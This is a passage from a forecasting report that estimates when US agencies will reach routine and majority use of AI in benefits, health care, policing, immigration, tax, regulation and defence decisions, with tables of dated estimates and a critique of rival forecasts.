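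The starting dates come from projects that agencies have disclosed. For tax, the IRS has a pilot in which an AI agent prepares fraud cases, and January 2026 is a guess at when that work began. The legal allowance for tax is short because Congress has already exempted software-calculated penalties from the requirement for a supervisor's approval. The date for regulation is when the press reported DOGE's tool for finding rules to repeal, and the date for defence is when an official confirmed that Maven was helping to find targets. No agency has announced Level 3 projects for immigration applications or arrests, so both rows include an assumed one-year wait.

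The regulation estimate uses the Level 2 speed factor of 1.7, because a tool that reads published rules needs no connection to case records. The defence estimate uses the higher multiplier because the military tends to depend on a few very large contracts. The weight on older decision software applies only to benefits, immigration and tax, where one or a few agencies handle many similar cases.

The formula doesn't help with Medicare, where companies have reviewed requests with AI since January 2026, because the uncertainty is about how they use it now. Given the report that Oklahoma's contractor approves 88% of requests immediately, there is perhaps a 45% chance that at least one contractor already works at Level 3 or 4, so the median date is 2027.

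The time from first use to use in half of cases is shortest where a single national agency runs everything. It is longest for arrests and rulemaking, where each office decides for itself. For these, the best guide is the slow cloud adoption rate, plus a year for withdrawals.

For Level 4, the formula uses the full 42 months and allows more time for law and review: two years for tax, four for immigration, and five for disability and defence. It also adds a year between first use and use in half of cases, because governments are more likely to withdraw Level 4 systems.

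The dates in the next table are this report's own estimates. The first year is the median, and the years in brackets are the 80% range. "2050+" means after 2050 or never. An AI system counts if it plays at least the given role, so a Level 4 use also counts towards Level 3.

| Function | Level 3, first routine use | Level 3, half of cases | Level 4, first routine use | Level 4, half of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
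| Benefits | 2030 (2027–2037) | 2036 (2030–2050+) | 2038 (2030–2050+) | 2050+ (2038–2050+) |
| Health care | 2027 (2026–2033) | 2032 (2027–2050+) | 2028 (2026–2038) | 2034 (2028–2050+) |
| Policing | 2035 (2028–2050+) | 2048 (2036–2050+) | 2050+ (2037–2050+) | 2050+ (2045–2050+) |
| Immigration | 2031 (2027–2040) | 2038 (2031–2050+) | 2036 (2029–2050+) | 2044 (2033–2050+) |
| Tax | 2029 (2027–2036) | 2034 (2029–2049) | 2032 (2028–2046) | 2038 (2030–2050+) |
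| Regulation | 2029 (2026–2040) | 2042 (2030–2050+) | 2050+ (2034–2050+) | 2050+ (2042–2050+) |
| Defence | 2030 (2026–2043) | 2040 (2029–2050+) | 2037 (2028–2050+) | 2048 (2033–2050+) |

The ranges for areas other than benefits are judgements, modelled on the disability range and widened where the evidence is mostly press reports. Changing the starting date by a year moves the estimated date of first use by a year. An extra year of law and review delays first use by 13 months where the estimate uses only the formula, and by about nine months where older systems have a third of the weight.

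The choice of which decision to track can affect a forecast as much as any input. If the immigration row counted ICE's face scans instead of applications, it would put first use at Level 3 in 2025, assuming Thompson's account of the scans is right. The defence row leaves out missile defences that already fire automatically. Dates after about 2035 are the least reliable, because the method assumes that agencies, courts and Congress will keep working much as they do today.

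### Slow adoption, then a rush

Other forecasters have reached different conclusions, partly because they forecast different things. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) expects the US government to fall further behind private companies in using AI. Agencies have few technical staff, slow purchasing, old systems and little reward for employees who take risks, and Vaintrob thinks these obstacles will last. Companies that use AI well also gain money and experience that help them use the next version, so the gap grows even if the government's delay stays the same.

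The paper appeared in April 2025, before GSA's $1 deals and GenAI.mil. Access to chatbots has since spread faster than its reasoning would suggest, but the obstacles it lists are much the same ones that hold agencies back at Level 3.

Vaintrob also warns that slow adoption could end in a rush, in which an agency might install advanced AI with too little testing after a crisis or a sudden change of priorities. England's exam formula and the Medicare pilot each took only about half a year, so governments can move that fast. If there is a 15% chance of such a crisis before 2030, the median for disability claims moves earlier by less than half a year. The crisis risk has a larger effect on the early end of the range and on the chance of a withdrawal, which would probably be closer to 40% than to 20%.

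### Do institutions set the pace?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that organisations and institutions limit how fast a technology spreads, however capable it becomes. They expect adoption to lag decades behind invention where mistakes have serious consequences.

Britain's experience supports longer timelines. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports that public service productivity there rose only about 0.2% a year from 1997 to 2019, despite two decades of government digital programmes. The paper's own survey of 3,362 public employees in ten countries, conducted in March 2025, suggests that simple uses spread faster. In Britain, 55% had used generative AI, up from 22% in the team's 2023 survey. In the United States, 70% had used it at work,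 but only 32% said their organisation had adopted AI, so many staff were using it without waiting for their employer.

Respondents used AI mainly for emails and documents, and least when working directly with the public. Between 25% and 32% of respondents in Britain, the EU and the United States had used AI that supports decisions. These figures are hard to apply to a benefits office because the survey's definition of such AI was about medical decisions. The respondents were also volunteers from an online panel, who are probably keener on technology than their colleagues.

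In the disability calculation, even if AI became so capable that buying and installing it took no time, law and review would still take 12 × 1.1, or 13.2, months from whenever officials chose to start. Better AI could therefore save at most 38.5 of the 51.7 months. The institutional view is too strong if it means that capability makes no difference, but better software does not make officials approve the project.

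Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would grow, but IDC's forecast that the cloud would take half of federal IT spending by 2018 was far too high. Someone who has been surprised by AI's progress has reason to raise the speed factor towards 2, but would need separate evidence to change the starting date or the legal allowance.

### Consultancies, expert panels and prediction markets

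The boldest published forecasts come from the consultancy Gartner. In March, Gartner (2026) predicted that at least 80% of governments will use AI agents to automate routine decision-making by 2028. Gartner (2025) had forecast that in 2029, 60% of government agencies would use agents to automate over half of their transactions with citizens.

The 80% is a share of governments, so a country could count toward it with a single agent that renews parking permits. Transactions also include tasks that aren't decisions, such as changing an address. The March release cites a survey of 138 government respondents, but the survey covered obstacles and priorities and doesn't show how Gartner reached 80%. Gartner also sells advice on adopting these systems, which is a reason for some caution.

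In the same release, Gartner expects that by 2029, 70% of agencies will require explainable AI and a human in the loop for all automated decisions that affect services to citizens. Together, the two predictions describe Level 3 much more than Level 4. This is consistent with an earlier survey of 360 managers of business software at companies (Gartner, 2025). In that survey, 75% were piloting, deploying or already using some form of AI agent, but only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying agents that need no human oversight.

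The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected generative AI to assist 4% of all US work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, according to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*. The log-odds rise from −3.18 to −1.52, or 0.33 a year. At that rate, AI would assist half of work hours in about 2034. The rate is a little higher than the 0.25 for the cloud and lower than the 0.52 for public employees' use of AI. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, had a higher median for 2030, about 24%, and put the chance of a share above half at about one in five. Most of this assistance is Level 1, so the panel's numbers are best used to check the growth rate.

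The closest forecasting question about government itself is also the weakest evidence. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* was at 7.9% in January 2025, with a range of 3% to 23% and only 16 forecasters. On Manifold, a handful of traders put the same question at 34%. The Forecasting Research Institute devised the question to find early signs of catastrophic risk from AI, so it concerns something far more extreme than a benefits office at Level 3. The two estimates also differ fourfold and come from few people, so they shouldn't change any date in the table.

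The consultancy EY offers scenarios without probabilities. In its rapid-adoption scenario, AI approaches general-purpose reasoning by 2030 and many departments rely on advanced assistants for tasks such as analysis and drafting. Those are Level 1 tasks, for which agencies already use chatbots.

Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) argues instead that AI is already transforming government in small steps, largely without public notice or consent, citing private insurers' use of algorithms in Medicare. If that is right, some of the table's first-use dates are too late, because an office can drift from Level 2 to Level 3 without announcing it. The early ends of the ranges for health care, regulation and defence allow for this. For disability claims, a sharp rise in the number of claims each examiner decides would be evidence of drift.

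### What could change the dates by the end of 2027

A forecaster should revise the estimates when an event changes an input. The effects below are for disability claims at Level 3 unless the table gives another function.

| Event | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| A tool that recommends outcomes on disability claims appears in the AI inventory as a pilot | First use about 2 years earlier |
| Deployed high-impact uses grow by about 65% in the next inventory | Half of cases 1.5 years earlier |
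| They grow by only about 10% | Half of cases almost 3 years later |
| A court rules that an official must personally weigh the evidence before a denial | First use 1.5 years later |
| A court accepts a signature on a software recommendation as enough | First use 9 months earlier |
| A benefits scandal on the scale of Michigan's | First use at least 2 years later |
| Decisions per examiner rise by 20% or more in a year, with no simpler rules | First use about 1 year earlier |
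| Congress ends the Medicare pilot | Health care, first use at Level 3: from 2027 to about 2031 |

The inventory figures use the logistic curve. At the cloud's rate of 0.25 a year, a small share grows by about 28% a year, so growth at that pace would leave the estimates unchanged. Growth of 65% a year implies a rate of 0.5. The slow path from 5% to half would then take 5.9 years instead of 11.8, and the compromise with the fast path would fall from 4.9 years to 3.4. Growth of 10% a year implies a rate of 0.1 and a compromise of 7.7 years.

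The court rulings change the allowance for law and review from 12 months to either 36 months or zero. A ruling from one district court should count for perhaps half as much as the table shows until an appeals court confirms it, because the government could appeal or confine the change to one state. A scandal delays the start of work until at least January 2029, since officials who have just apologised for one system are unlikely to approve another before the next president takes office. For a scandal in a different function, six months is a reasonable allowance.

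The staffing signal, a 20% rise in decisions per examiner, would be about double the recent pace. The agency says its productivity rose by 10% in fiscal 2025 and 8% in fiscal 2026, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). Electronic records that arrive in seconds could explain some of the rise, so a forecaster should look for a second sign, such as more claimants winning on appeal. If the agency meets its 140-day target by hiring examiners, the estimated date should be about six months later.

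The Medicare decision could come first, because the pilot's funding expires on 11 December 2026. If Congress let the pilot end and a new administration tried again in January 2029, first use would come in 2031, after two years of work.

### Three common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to count tools instead of decisions, because governments publish counts of tools. A forecaster who applied the inventory's 69% growth to the share of disability claims would expect that share to rise from 5% to half in 5.6 years, whereas the cloud rate gives 11.8 years. Part of the inventory's growth also came from fuller reporting, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*.

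Researchers have begun to look for actual AI use in the documents that governments publish. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) found statistically significant signs of AI-assisted writing in four of ten series of documents from American and Chinese government-related sources by 2026, up from almost none in 2021. The method detects drafting, which is Level 1, but researchers could adapt it to denial letters, where a sudden uniformity in an office's reasons would be worth investigating.

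Official dates are also a poor guide to when things happen. FedScoop reported that internal guidance told agencies to submit their 2025 inventories by 4 November and publish them by 2 December. The November deadline fell during a government shutdown, and major agencies published in January. Deadlines for software that decides claims can slip by years, given that even a list of software came out weeks late. It is safer to treat an announced date as the early end of the range than as the median.

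Forecasters can also mistake a change in terminology for a trend. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) reports that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, and *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that agencies have followed it unevenly. A keyword search of budgets or contracts for "AI" could therefore show a false decline in 2027.

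The reverse error is possible too. The Social Security Administration's *Super intelligence at Social Security* now states that the agency has used super intelligence for more than 20 years. FedScoop noted that the AI use case inventory had slightly different categories in 2024, when "mission enabling" was by far the most common, and FedManager's *OMB Issuing Updated Guidance on AI Use Cases* reported that the newer form drops some separate questions about deployment dates. A forecaster should calculate growth rates only from systems matched across both years, even if that leaves a much smaller sample.
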